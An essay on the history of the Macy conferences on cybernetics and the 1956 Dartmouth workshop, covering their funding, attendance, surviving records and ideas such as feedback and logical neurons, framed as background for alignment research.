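# How the Macy conferences and the Dartmouth workshop shaped cybernetics and early AI, and what that suggests for alignment research

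## The two meetings and what is known about them

The Macy conferences on cybernetics were ten meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity in New York, held between March 1946 and April 1953. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists met for about two days each time to discuss how machines, animals and societies regulate themselves. The Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence was a single workshop held at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire, for about eight weeks in the summer of 1956. About twenty people attended for at least part of it to discuss how to build a machine that thinks. Short histories usually trace the origin of cybernetics to the conferences and that of artificial intelligence (AI) to the workshop.

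People still credit the Dartmouth workshop with founding AI. In announcing a conference for the seventieth anniversary, Dartmouth (2026) wrote that the workshop "launched the field of artificial intelligence". In the college's alumni magazine, Hertog (2026) quotes the mathematician Dan Rockmore as saying that "AI was born here at Dartmouth". The Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the papers of the foundation that funded the summer workshop, calls it the widely acknowledged founding moment of AI. The college and the funder's archive both have an interest in the claim, but Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook also dates the birth of AI to that summer. The Macy story has been met with more doubt, even from a source that would be expected to favor it. Writing for the American Society for Cybernetics, Randall Whitaker (2003) says in *The Macy Conferences* that he came to regard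 much of what he had believed about them as mythology.

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Since 2015, alignment researchers have held many meetings, some for specialists and some deliberately mixed. Anyone who hopes such a meeting will found or redirect a field is relying, knowingly or not, on some view of what happened in 1946 and 1956.

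### From a wartime meeting to ten conferences

The mathematician Norbert Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for steersman and used it as the title of a 1948 book. He defined it as the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and the Macy group extended it to societies. Its central idea is feedback, which means using the difference between a result and a goal to correct the next action. Feedback is a case of circular causality, in which a chain of causes returns to its starting point.

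The American Society for Cybernetics' *History of Cybernetics* begins before the first Macy conference, with a May 1942 meeting on "Cerebral Inhibition". Frank Fremont-Smith, of the Macy Foundation's medical office, invited a small group to discuss hypnotism and the conditioned reflex. The meeting is remembered because the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth used it to present ideas he had been working out with Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow.

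Rosenblueth's subject was purpose. Scientists had long distrusted teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its goals, because it seems to let a future state cause a present one. Feedback offered an explanation that relies only on the present and the immediate past. An animal or a machine can home in on a goal by continually adjusting to the results of what it has just done. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow published this argument in 1943 as "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology".

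The anthropologist Margaret Mead later claimed that she was so absorbed in the talk that she did not notice she had broken a tooth. She and Rosenblueth joined the core group, the standing members of the later conferences, as did four others who were there in 1942: the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, the psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie and Lawrence Frank, a former Macy executive. Wiener did not attend the 1942 meeting.

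The war then scattered them. McCulloch and Bateson each pressed Fremont-Smith for a follow-up meeting, and the first conference opened in New York on 8 March 1946. McCulloch chaired the whole series. The group met nine times at the Beekman Hotel and a tenth time in Princeton, New Jersey. The foundation also ran other series, on subjects from blood clotting to ageing, but "the Macy conferences" usually means these ten. The organisers changed the title several times.

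| Conference | Date | Title | Main record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | March 1946 | Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems | McCulloch's later summary; private papers |
| 2nd and 3rd | October 1946, March 1947 | Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems | McCulloch's summary; private papers |
| 4th and 5th | October 1947, March 1948 | Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems | McCulloch's reports; private papers |
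| 6th | March 1949 | As for the 4th and 5th | Edited transcript |
| 7th to 10th | March 1950, 1951 and 1952; April 1953 | Cybernetics: Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems | Edited transcripts |

The word "cybernetics" headed the programme only from the seventh conference. According to Whitaker, Heinz von Foerster, a newcomer from Vienna who edited the proceedings, suggested it because his English was still limited and he found the old title difficult. Whitaker says the change had little to do with members feeling that they now belonged to a new discipline. If that is right, the name is weak evidence that the group set out to found a field.

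### The summer at Dartmouth

Ten years after the first Macy conference, people who wanted to build thinking machines still had no agreed name for their field. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* lists cybernetics, automata theory and "complex information processing" among the candidates. Automata studies, the mathematical study of abstract machines, was the most modest label. John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories used it as the title of a 1956 collection of papers.

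Researchers also disagreed about method. Some worked on neural networks, systems of simple connected units modelled loosely on nerve cells. Others were beginning to write programs that solve problems by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules, an approach now called symbolic AI. The Dartmouth workshop drew researchers from both groups.

On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence". Marvin Minsky was then at Harvard, and the other two signatories were Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. Their proposal contains the first known use of the term "artificial intelligence". The foundation gave about half the money they requested. The first participants arrived in Hanover the following June and had the top floor of the mathematics department to themselves. On most weekdays, someone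 led a discussion of his own ideas. Grace Solomonoff compares the workshop to "an eight-week conference party".

Her figure for the workshop's length is eight weeks, but other sources differ. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes a five-week gathering, a figure that seems to come from the grant. According to the center's account of the correspondence, McCarthy had requested $13,500 for two months, and on 30 November 1955 Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. The usual figure in histories is six weeks, which The Dartmouth (2023), the college's student newspaper, repeats.

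The evidence that the Dartmouth workshop lasted eight weeks comes from people who attended. Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher who stayed for the whole summer, wrote that it ran from about 18 June to 17 August, and he gave a talk on the last day. Trenchard More, a student of Rochester's who attended for three weeks, recorded the fifth week in his notes as 16 to 20 July. That means the first week began on 18 June, the date Solomonoff gives. The workshop therefore lasted closer to nine weeks than eight, and the shorter figures are hard to defend.

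Even so, the figure for the workshop's length is how long it stayed open. Only McCarthy, Minsky and Solomonoff were there throughout, and many people came for a day or less.

### How good the records are

The record of the Macy conferences is thinnest for the early meetings, which matter most in judging whether the conversations shaped cybernetics. The organisers tried to record the first meetings on audio and largely failed. McCulloch began to circulate summaries after the third meeting. Von Foerster, with help from Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, prepared proceedings for print only from the sixth, when Wiener's book was already out. Evidence about the early conversations therefore comes from McCulloch's reports, participants' surviving notes and people's memories. The later volumes are far richer, but they are edited texts, and all three editors took part in the conferences.

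The transcripts in *Cybernetics*, Claus Pias's 2016 reissue of the proceedings, start with 1949. It is easy to overestimate how much survives, because the book's subtitle gives the dates 1946–1953 and Leuphana University's entry says it contains transcripts of all ten conferences. A library catalogue gives the corrected dates. The last of the proceedings does include a retrospective by the chairman, McCulloch's *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, but it is seven pages long and he wrote it when the series was ending.

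The 1942 meeting has no proceedings either, but it is usable as evidence because Rosenblueth and his co-authors set out their views at the time in the 1943 paper. The evidence for how his talk affected the audience is mostly later testimony, including the story of the broken tooth.

Dartmouth left even less of an official record. John McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, states that there was no report on the summer, although the participants exchanged many documents. He also lost his list of who attended. In March 1956, Minsky recommended Solomonoff to the other organisers as a man who "incessantly fills notebooks" and thought that, with him present, much of the report might write itself. Solomonoff's notebooks survive.

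Ray Solomonoff's notes, together with More's, are now the best source for the Dartmouth summer, though neither man was writing for historians. More listed 32 people, ranked by a mixture of attendance, interest and "suggested attendance", and included Wiener. Solomonoff's list of people who actually came has 20 entries, one of them identified only as a colleague's friend, and omits Wiener. His notes on particular days cover talks by seven people. These don't include Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who came for only a few days, although their theorem-proving program impressed McCarthy more than anything else that summer. A history based on these papers will tend to give more attention to the people who stayed longer. Grace Solomonoff, Ray's widow, acknowledges this by calling her account a "Ray's eye view".

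The Rockefeller file contains letters and dollar amounts, mostly from before the event. For the rest, historians have recollections, of which McCarthy's are the fullest. He warned in 1987 that he had consulted no documents and that "a historian is required for that". *The Dartmouth Workshop*, his second account, written nineteen years later, adds that he remembered well only what touched his own interests. The warnings are justified, since he dated his arrival at Dartmouth to February 1955 in the first account and 1954 in the second, and he recalled asking the foundation for $15,000 when the archive records $13,500.

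Each of these slips is minor, but together they suggest caution about larger claims with the same kind of support. For instance, the claim that Solomonoff's ideas drew Minsky away from neural networks and towards symbols rests mainly on what Minsky wrote and said more than fifty years later.

### The historians

Three scholars have done the most to investigate the founding stories, each with a different aim. Steve Joshua Heims, a physicist who had begun during the Vietnam War to wonder where post-war science was heading, wrote about the Macy conferences in *The Cybernetics Group* (1991). He focused on the psychologists, anthropologists, sociologists and psychiatrists, and largely left out the engineers, biologists and mathematicians. He first planned to assess what each person had contributed to his or her discipline, but he admits that the material "simply would not cohere". He then turned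 to the conversations themselves and to how small elite groups decide what a field will count as valid and worth funding, and this is where the book is valuable. Heims describes it as one person's interpretation of portions of the series, so we can't infer anything about the engineering side from its omission.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy also studied the Macy conferences. In *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), he treats cybernetics as the ancestor of artificial intelligence and cognitive science and, in Whitaker's reading, as one from which both fields strayed. Beyond this thesis, he has influenced how people picture the conferences. The American Society for Cybernetics uses his grouping of the topics in its summary because no other description of the conferences' content was available.

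Ronald Kline connects the two meetings. In *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2011), he used unpublished archives to find out how the workshop came about and how cybernetics, automata studies and artificial intelligence were related in the 1950s. Grace Solomonoff cites a phrase from this article, "a piece of AI mythology", as the sceptical view of Dartmouth. Kline's later book, *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), has a wider aim. A reviewer writes in *Information, cybernetics and the second industrial revolution* that Kline wanted to explain why we came to believe that we live in an information age.

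Whitaker's essay is slighter than any of these, and he offers it as one person's opinion, but it contains the sharpest challenge to the usual story. He argues that circular causality, feedback and a respectable account of purpose were all under discussion in 1942, that social scientists were already excited by them, and that the ten conferences amplified cybernetics without creating it. A similar doubt applies to Dartmouth, since Newell and Simon had been working on thinking programs since 1954. A field did follow each meeting, but some of its main ideas came earlier, so it remains an open question how much of each field's development the meetings caused.

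## Who took part and how the discussions ran

Frank Fremont-Smith, who funded the Macy conferences with a foundation's money, believed that scientists in different fields needed to talk to one another. He was already running such meetings when McCulloch and Bateson asked him for one on feedback. At Dartmouth, the scientists had to persuade a funder who doubted that their subject was ready. This difference affected who attended each meeting and how long they stayed.

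### A medical charity that paid for conversation

Kate Macy Ladd endowed the foundation in 1930 in memory of her father, Josiah Macy Jr., a philanthropist who had died young of yellow fever. The family's money came from shipping and later from industry, and had no connection with the department store. The foundation existed to advance medicine, and its officers held conferences because they worried that medical specialists had become isolated from one another. According to the Macy Foundation's own history (2012), the conference and publication programme started before the end of the Second World War, and after the war the foundation turned its main effort to the science faculties of medical schools. The conferences continued until 1960. Of about 160 in all, ten were on cybernetics. These had the most varied membership of any Macy series, which made them the hardest to organise.

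*The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, by the American Society for Cybernetics, credits Fremont-Smith and Lawrence Frank with getting the Macy Foundation, a medical charity, to pay mathematicians and anthropologists to discuss feedback. Frank, Fremont-Smith's friend and mentor, had been a senior executive at the foundation in the late 1930s. His subject was child development. He had read the physiologist Walter Cannon's 1929 work on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its internal conditions steady, and wondered how it might apply to children. By the time of the conferences he was a consultant, and he was good at starting programmes and advancing other people's careers. Fremont-Smith was a physician who had helped set up an informal circle around 1930 to discuss homeostasis and the physiology of nerves. He joined the foundation in 1936. Pias, in *The Age of Cybernetics*, remarks that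 people had good reason to call him Mr Interdisciplinary Conference. Both men were interested in self-regulation well before Wiener named cybernetics.

As chairman, McCulloch had to make sure that the talk crossed disciplinary boundaries, and Fremont-Smith occasionally stepped in as referee. Whitaker thinks McCulloch may have been the most influential participant, since he chaired all ten meetings, but that Frank and Fremont-Smith may have mattered most in starting the series and keeping it going. Fremont-Smith opened the first conference by telling the members that "each group, when it comes together, is an experiment", and that the foundation would plan more meetings if this one excited them enough to want another. By that standard, the series could succeed for years without producing a theory or a joint project.

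Each conference lasted two full days, except the last, which lasted three. The group met twice a year at first and once a year from 1948. Some members gave papers, but Fremont-Smith wanted them to bring work in progress, and he valued free discussion over authoritative statements. Listeners could interrupt, a practice he defended in a 1969 article called "The Neurological Justification for the Use of Interruption in Communication". The foundation printed the informal discussions from the sixth to ninth conferences so that people outside the group could follow experts who were still making up their minds.

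The first morning's programme shows how the organisers hoped the discussions would work. According to Whitaker, they paired von Neumann, who spoke on digital computers, with the neurophysiologist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who spoke on the nervous system. In the next session, Wiener described self-regulating machines and Rosenblueth described purposive behaviour in animals. Each pair consisted of a mathematician and a physiologist who might turn out to be working on the same problem.

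*Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) reports that participants explicitly wanted to develop a common language. Frank raised the need for one at the first conference, and Fremont-Smith repeated it at the start of every meeting. At the sixth, in 1949, he was still appealing for better communication across the sciences, which suggests that the group still lacked a common language. Letting anyone interrupt makes it hard for one discipline to lecture the others, but it also makes it hard to reach a conclusion. Ralph Gerard, a neurophysiologist in the core group, reportedly complained that tangents led to further tangents and that the group seldom finished a line of argument.

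### The core group by discipline

Fremont-Smith first planned to invite people from biology, neurophysiology and mathematics, the fields closest to the work of McCulloch and his collaborator Walter Pitts. Bateson persuaded him to add social and behavioural scientists. The core group that met in March 1946 had 21 members, including Fremont-Smith. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Coalescence of Cybernetics* lists a discipline for 18 of them. The artist Suzanne Treister's *Macy Conferences Attendees* supplies most of the missing disciplines, both for the original members and for those who joined later.

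| Field | Original members, March 1946 | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Wiener, von Neumann, Pitts, Savage | |
| Physiology and neuroanatomy | Rosenblueth, Lorente de Nó, Gerard, von Bonin | |
| Psychology | Lewin, Klüver, Harrower | Marquis, Schneirla, Teuber, Bavelas |
| Psychiatry | McCulloch, Kubie | Brosin |
| Anthropology, sociology and other social science | Mead, Bateson, Lazarsfeld, Frank | |
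| Engineering | Bigelow | von Foerster |
| Ecology | Hutchinson | |
| Philosophy | Northrop | |
| Foundation staff | Fremont-Smith | |

Psychologists, psychiatrists, physiologists and one neuroanatomist made up nine of the 21 core members at the first conference. Five of the six people who joined the group later were psychologists or psychiatrists, which brought the total to fourteen of 27. Whitaker's claim that most participants came from psychology and the sciences of the nervous system is therefore not quite right for the original core group, but it is true of the enlarged one.

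The core group at the Macy conferences never had a physicist or a chemist, although the members often talked about physical and chemical systems. Only Hutchinson, an ecologist, and the medical researchers represented biology. Engineers had been analysing feedback for about twenty years, yet no guest spoke about that work. Linguists came as a group only to the fifth conference. The one philosopher, F. S. C. Northrop, spoke at the first meeting about deriving ethics from science, found that the others were not interested, and rarely spoke again. The group had two women, Mead and the psychologist Molly Harrower, until Harrower resigned.

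Paul Lazarsfeld was the only sociologist in the core group. He saw this as a problem, and at the first conference he proposed a separate meeting for social scientists, which Bateson organised for September 1946. Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, the two sociologists who would do most to popularise systems thinking, came to hear Wiener and von Neumann, but neither attended any of the main conferences. Frank arranged another side meeting that October through the New York Academy of Sciences, with Wiener, McCulloch and Hutchinson among the speakers. These two meetings brought the ideas to people outside the core group. Lazarsfeld stopped coming after the fifth conference.

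### Did an economist attend?

At the first conference, Wiener and von Neumann both claimed that their theories would be useful in economics and political science. Whitaker writes that no participant came from either discipline, but a list of participants that circulates online includes the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and Whitaker is wrong if Morgenstern attended. According to Econlib's *Oskar Morgenstern*, he is best known for *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which he wrote with von Neumann.

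The better evidence supports Whitaker. Whitaker also lists the guests at each of the ten conferences, relying on Heims's research, and Morgenstern is not among them. The online list gives no date for his attendance. It also omits the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler and the geneticist Max Delbrück, who certainly came, so its compiler was not working from a full record. The article *The Macy Conferences on Cybernetics* names ten disciplines that took part, from mathematics to sociology, and economics is not one of them.

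Whitaker's guest list is incomplete, although he calls it definitive. It omits Köhler from the fourth conference, even though Whitaker describes the talk Köhler gave there, so a missing name does not prove that the person stayed away. But no conference, paper or remark is connected with Morgenstern, and someone could easily have added him by mistake to a list of von Neumann's colleagues because he was von Neumann's co-author. Most probably he did not attend. Even if he did, economics had no standing member, and the group heard about it only from mathematicians. At the eighth conference, for instance, the statistician Leonard Savage presented a theory of decision based on measurable utility, and McCulloch objected that real choices can seldom be reduced to a single scale.

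### Guests who did not come back

Fremont-Smith meant to have no more than five guests per conference. He exceeded that at the third, and by the ninth there were nine. Whitaker's lists contain 44 guests, of whom 37 came only once. Six returned as guests, including Shannon and a man named Bowman, who each came three times. The remaining guest, Hans-Lukas Teuber, attended the fourth conference and joined the core group at the fifth.

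Köhler was the guest the group had most wanted. He was a founder of Gestalt psychology, which holds that people perceive whole patterns rather than assembling them from separate sensations. At the second conference, the members could not agree on what "Gestalt" or "field" meant and decided to wait until Köhler could explain. Bateson and Northrop each told McCulloch afterwards that this was a mistake. Bateson feared that a quarrel within psychology would take over a meeting meant for many disciplines. Northrop wanted to stay closer to mathematics and neurophysiology.

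They were largely right. Köhler cancelled his visit to the third conference after Kurt Lewin, a core member and fellow psychologist, died shortly before it. When he spoke in October 1947, Pitts and McCulloch attacked his account of perception as theory without evidence, and he showed no interest in returning. Harrower and Teuber were unhappy with how the group had received him, and Harrower threatened to resign. The others talked her out of it, but she had left by the sixth conference.

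Delbrück's case is harder to explain. Von Neumann, who was working on self-reproducing machines, had lobbied for a geneticist, and Delbrück was his choice. The members expected him to join the core group, but he attended only the fifth conference, in the spring of 1948. He later told Heims that the meeting was "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Mead and Bateson had given the whole first day to language, and the second went mostly to Wiener on order and chaos, Pitts on the pecking order of chickens and the anthropologist Dorothy Lee on the idea of "I". A geneticist might understandably have felt out of place. But Delbrück made the remark in the 1960s, and Whitaker reasonably warns that his irritation may have grown with time.

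Bateson and Hutchinson wanted the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson to join the core group after he spoke at the third conference. Other members thought his talk on child psychiatry lacked rigour and blocked him. Erikson, in turn, disliked the group's preoccupation with machines.

All three guests had sponsors inside the group, as was usual. Members invited acquaintances, often those who shared their outlook. Whitaker argues that this practice kept the group divided into the same camps from beginning to end. The three cases fit his argument, since in each one a faction brought in a champion and another faction (or, for Delbrück, the programme) put him off. A new guest also had only two days to join a conversation that the others had been having for years, which alone might account for many of the single visits. Some people did join easily. Von Foerster says in *Ethics and Second order Cybernetics*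 that he entered the group "by pure coincidence", and he left his first meeting as editor of its proceedings.

### Paying for Dartmouth

The money for Dartmouth also came from the medical side of a foundation. McCarthy first approached the Rockefeller Foundation in early 1955. In June, he and Shannon met Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, who was very unsure that there would be money for anything so visionary. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation had supported Wiener and Rosenblueth's work on feedback in the body in the 1940s. Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, had written a book with Shannon on the mathematics of communication, but he was lukewarm about the proposal and left the decision to Morison.

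McCarthy had requested $13,500 for two months. Morison's letter offered $7,500 for five weeks, explaining that mathematical models of thought were "still difficult to grasp very clearly" and that this justified "a modest gamble for exploring a new approach". The letter is candid, and its reasoning is sensible for a funder who can't judge a field but suspects that it matters. Morison shortened the meeting, but he did not ask the organisers to sharpen the question or choose among their approaches himself.

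McCarthy's request works out at about $1,600 a week and Morison's offer at $1,500, so the foundation kept nearly to the weekly rate and cut the time. The organisers then stretched the workshop to almost nine weeks. Spread evenly, the grant would have come to a little over $800 a week, about half the rate McCarthy had requested. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation supported their own researchers, which allowed a larger workshop than the grant alone could have funded, but these employers also wanted their researchers back.

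McCarthy had intended the whole group to meet for the whole summer. He later said this did not happen because the foundation had not given "anywhere near enough money" and because the participants had other commitments, so they came at different times and for short periods.

There is stronger evidence that other commitments limited attendance than that a shortage of money did. Rochester's employer, IBM, was paying for his time, but he still missed three weeks because he was busy with its new computer, the 704. He sent his student More in his place.

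### Who was expected and who came

The Dartmouth organisers chose people much as the Macy group chose guests. At the June 1955 meeting with Morison, they suggested people whose work they knew, including von Neumann, the psychologist Donald Hebb and two British researchers, Ross Ashby and Donald MacKay. McCarthy visited Newell and Simon in Pittsburgh, and they agreed to take part. Minsky pushed for Oliver Selfridge, who had worked in Wiener's circle, and recommended Ray Solomonoff as a "best buy".

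On 26 May 1956, about three weeks before the workshop began, McCarthy sent Morison a list of eleven names. Grace Solomonoff reproduces the list, which readers can check against her husband's notes on what happened.

| Person | Announced for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, Ray Solomonoff | Whole period | Stayed throughout |
| Minsky | Whole period | Stayed throughout, but missed some sessions |
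| Bigelow | Whole period | Came for part of it; spoke on 15 August |
| MacKay, Holland | Whole period | Did not come |
| Shannon | Four weeks | Came; heard Solomonoff's talk on 10 July |
| Rochester | Four weeks | Came for part of the summer; More replaced him for three weeks |
| Selfridge | Four weeks | Came; length of stay uncertain |
| Newell, Simon | First two weeks | Came for a few days |

By May, McCarthy had already given up his original plan for the Dartmouth workshop, because five of the eleven people expected had promised four weeks or less. Nine of the eleven came, but only three of the six who were supposed to stay for the whole period did so.

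Ray Solomonoff's list of attendees has twenty names, eleven of which were not on McCarthy's list. These additions, replacements and visitors included More, Ashby, McCulloch, the mathematicians John Nash and Abraham Robinson, and Arthur Samuel, who was writing a program to play checkers. This openness brought in some of the summer's most interesting speakers, but it made joint work harder to plan because nobody could know who would be there the following week.

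### Two weeks of attendance

More took attendance for two of the three weeks he spent at Dartmouth. In the week of 16 July, the same four people came every day (McCarthy, More, Solomonoff and Solomonoff's friend Tom Etter), and the following week was busier.

| Day | Present |
|---|---|
| Monday 23 July | Ashby, McCarthy, Minsky, More, Solomonoff |
| Tuesday 24 July | Ashby, Culver, McCarthy, McCulloch, Minsky, More, Solomonoff |
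| Wednesday 25 July | McCarthy, Minsky, More, Solomonoff |
| Thursday 26 July | McCarthy, Minsky, More, Robinson, Solomonoff |
| Friday 27 July | McCarthy, More, Robinson |

Average attendance over the ten days was 4.4 people. Only McCarthy and More attended all ten. Minsky was there for four, which fits More's later impression that Solomonoff attended more often than Minsky. The statement in histories that three people stayed throughout can only mean that they spent the summer in Hanover, not that all three were in the classroom every day.

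More's record is not perfect. His notes describe McCulloch discussing Turing machines on 25 July, but his attendance list for that day omits McCulloch. These two weeks also may not have been typical. On 7 August, when McCarthy failed to persuade the group to take on a joint chess project, Solomonoff noted the views of seven people besides himself. Still, eight is close to the most who ever attended a daily session.

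### Twenty-one days and nine weeks

The Macy group met for 21 days spread over seven years. The Dartmouth workshop ran for about 45 weekdays in a single summer, which gave it about twice as much meeting time, but far more people attended each Macy session. If twenty were present on a typical day, the Macy meetings took up some 420 days of people's time, against about 200 at Dartmouth if More's two-week stay was typical. By these rough estimates, Dartmouth was the more intensive of the two for only three or four people.

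The Macy conferences deliberately mixed disciplines. Dartmouth was narrower, since nearly everyone who came wanted to build or describe a thinking machine. The Rockefeller Archive Center emphasises that Dartmouth brought together people with disparate specialties, and this is partly true, as Ashby and McCulloch were psychiatrists by training. But no anthropologist or sociologist came, and Hebb, the psychologist the organisers had suggested, is not on either of the surviving attendance lists. Four of the twenty people on Solomonoff's list had also been to Macy conferences: McCulloch, Bigelow, Shannon and Ashby.

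Ashby described the same invention at both meetings. His homeostat was an electrical device that rearranged its own connections until it became stable. At the ninth Macy conference, in 1952, he presented it to one of the largest gatherings of the series, and Bigelow and Pitts pressed him to explain in what sense it learned. On 23 July 1956 he described it to four people at Dartmouth. Solomonoff noted that the machine kept no memory of earlier solutions, so after learning a second task it needed as long as before to relearn the first. More noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. Both audiences identified learning as the weak point, and the smaller one stated the problem in a form that someone could work on, though one speaker is not much to generalise from.

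The Macy group met repeatedly, which gave members time to change in response to one another in a way that a single summer could not. Alex Bavelas arrived in 1948 as a follower of Lewin's psychology and by 1951 was describing small groups in the more exact terms of information theory. Lawrence Kubie, after years of attacks on psychoanalysis, presented himself in 1952 as a naturalist who merely observed emotions. Whitaker reads Kubie's change as defensive, and it may have been, but it still took several meetings.

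The same people kept meeting, but they did not come to agree. In 1950 Gerard made much the same argument about whether the brain is digital that he had made in 1946, and the members found the debate that followed frustrating. The group also lost members. Wiener and von Neumann both stopped attending before the eighth conference. At the ninth, McCulloch complained of clashing schedules and of secret work that von Neumann and Bavelas could not discuss. The organisers held the tenth in Princeton, supposedly for von Neumann's convenience, although he had already stopped attending. By then, five of the original 21 members had died, resigned or stopped coming. That is a low rate of loss for seven years, probably due as much to Fremont-Smith's hospitality as to the ideas.

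At Dartmouth, people who stayed had the advantage of being able to return to a question the next morning. Solomonoff once asked McCarthy how a machine might predict the continuation of a long sequence of symbols, and McCarthy answered the following day. Solomonoff still remembered the exchange forty years later, and he wrote 175 pages of notes on the subject that summer. Such exchanges depended on living in the same small town for weeks, which few participants did. Newell and Simon, who had the most advanced program, were among those who left early, and there was no second summer workshop where the discussions could resume.

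The Macy group left a much better written record, but it too has important gaps, at the beginning and the end. Teuber thought the discussion at the tenth conference so empty that he threatened to resign as an editor if anyone published it. The others compromised by printing only the papers, two years later, so the last volume lacks the conversation that the format was meant to encourage. McCarthy hoped to present several reports from Dartmouth at a symposium in September 1956 but missed a deadline. In November he sent Morison Solomonoff's paper, and Morison replied that he was pleased to see some of the ideas worked out so fully. McCarthy also sent Solomonoff a preliminary list of 47 names, which mixed participants and visitors with people who were only interested in the subject.

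## How the Macy conferences defined their problems

When the Macy group first met, its members could already draw on two papers from 1943. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had described purpose as feedback, and McCulloch and Pitts had described nerve cells as elements of logic. Shannon published his measure of information in 1948, midway through the series. None of these ideas depends on what a thing is made of, so an anthropologist could use the same terms for a village as an engineer used for a gun turret, though it is harder to say whether they were studying the same problem.

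### Purpose as feedback

The purpose paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed but led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) deliberately ignores the inside of an object and examines only how the object and its surroundings affect each other. It defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. A torpedo that homes in on its target counts as purposeful, but a clock does not, because its orderly running is not directed at any final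 condition.

Some purposeful behaviour uses no feedback while it is under way. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that it has no time to correct the movement by sight, whereas a torpedo keeps correcting its course. Some feedback also involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, but a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, and someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone.

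Feedback works only if the corrections are the right size. Suppose a room is at 16 degrees and its thermostat, set to 20, changes the temperature at each step by half the remaining error. (Most household thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but the arithmetic is clearer this way.) The first error is 4 degrees, so the room warms by 2 degrees to 18, then to 19 and 19.5, getting closer to 20 each time. If the thermostat instead corrects by 2.5 times the error, the first correction is 10 degrees and takes the room to 26. The room is now 6 degrees too warm, so the next correction cools it by 15 degrees, to 11, and the one after heats it by 22.5, to 33.5.

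If the correction is *k* times the error, each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. The error halves at each step when *k* = 0.5, but when *k* = 2.5 it changes sign and grows by half, going from 4 to −6 to 9 to −13.5. The temperature settles at 20 only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised the runaway pattern in a medical condition. People with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, look normal at rest. But when one of them lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. A machine that chases a moving light and overshoots behaves similarly. Rosenblueth's group therefore suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. This is the best argument in the paper, because it gave physiologists a definite hypothesis about an organ, based on a fault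 that engineers understood. McCulloch later reported that Rosenblueth, Pitts and Wiener had quantitatively analysed clonus, a series of muscle contractions that occurs when the stretch reflex reinforces itself.

The paper's claims are narrower than its reputation suggests. It acknowledges that its definition of purpose is vague and that organisms and machines are likely to look very different inside. It notes, for instance, that a television receiver scans a picture one point at a time, while the human eye has more than 120 million receptors working side by side. It also declines to discuss causality.

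The philosopher Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, called the essay "highly original and provocative" and noted that it had become more significant than anyone had expected. The feedback account has difficulty explaining a search for something that isn't there. A man looking in a drawer for keys that he left at work has a purpose, but no signal from the keys can guide his hand. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, gave the example of a car that follows a man in order to run him down, and asked how the analysis would differ if a mechanism were steering instead of a driver. It would differ very little for a chase, but the example does not explain how a man can search for keys that aren't there.

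### Nerve cells as logic

In *From Logical Neurons to Poetic Embodiments of Mind*, Kay calls McCulloch and Pitts's paper, "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity", a classic "often cited but seldom read". The paper centres on an idealised neuron that, at any moment, fires if the number of active inputs reaches a threshold and otherwise does not. With two inputs, the threshold determines which logical operation the neuron performs.

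| Input A | Input B | Active inputs | Threshold 1 (OR) | Threshold 2 (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 | Silent | Silent |
| On | Off | 1 | Fires | Silent |
| Off | On | 1 | Fires | Silent |
| On | On | 2 | Fires | Fires |

An inhibitory input implements NOT by preventing a neuron from firing. Networks of these neurons can then represent any statement that combines simpler ones with AND, OR and NOT. If the connections form a loop, a signal can keep circulating after its cause has gone. At the first conference, McCulloch suggested that memory might work this way. He later thought that loops could logically account for all memory, but that this was physiologically unlikely.

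This let psychologists and logicians talk about ideas in terms of cells. In *How Nervous Structures Have Ideas*, McCulloch reasoned that a neuron's firing implies that the world was in one of the states that could have caused it. For example, a neuron with a threshold of 2, connected to one sensor for heat and one for light, fires only when something is both hot and bright.

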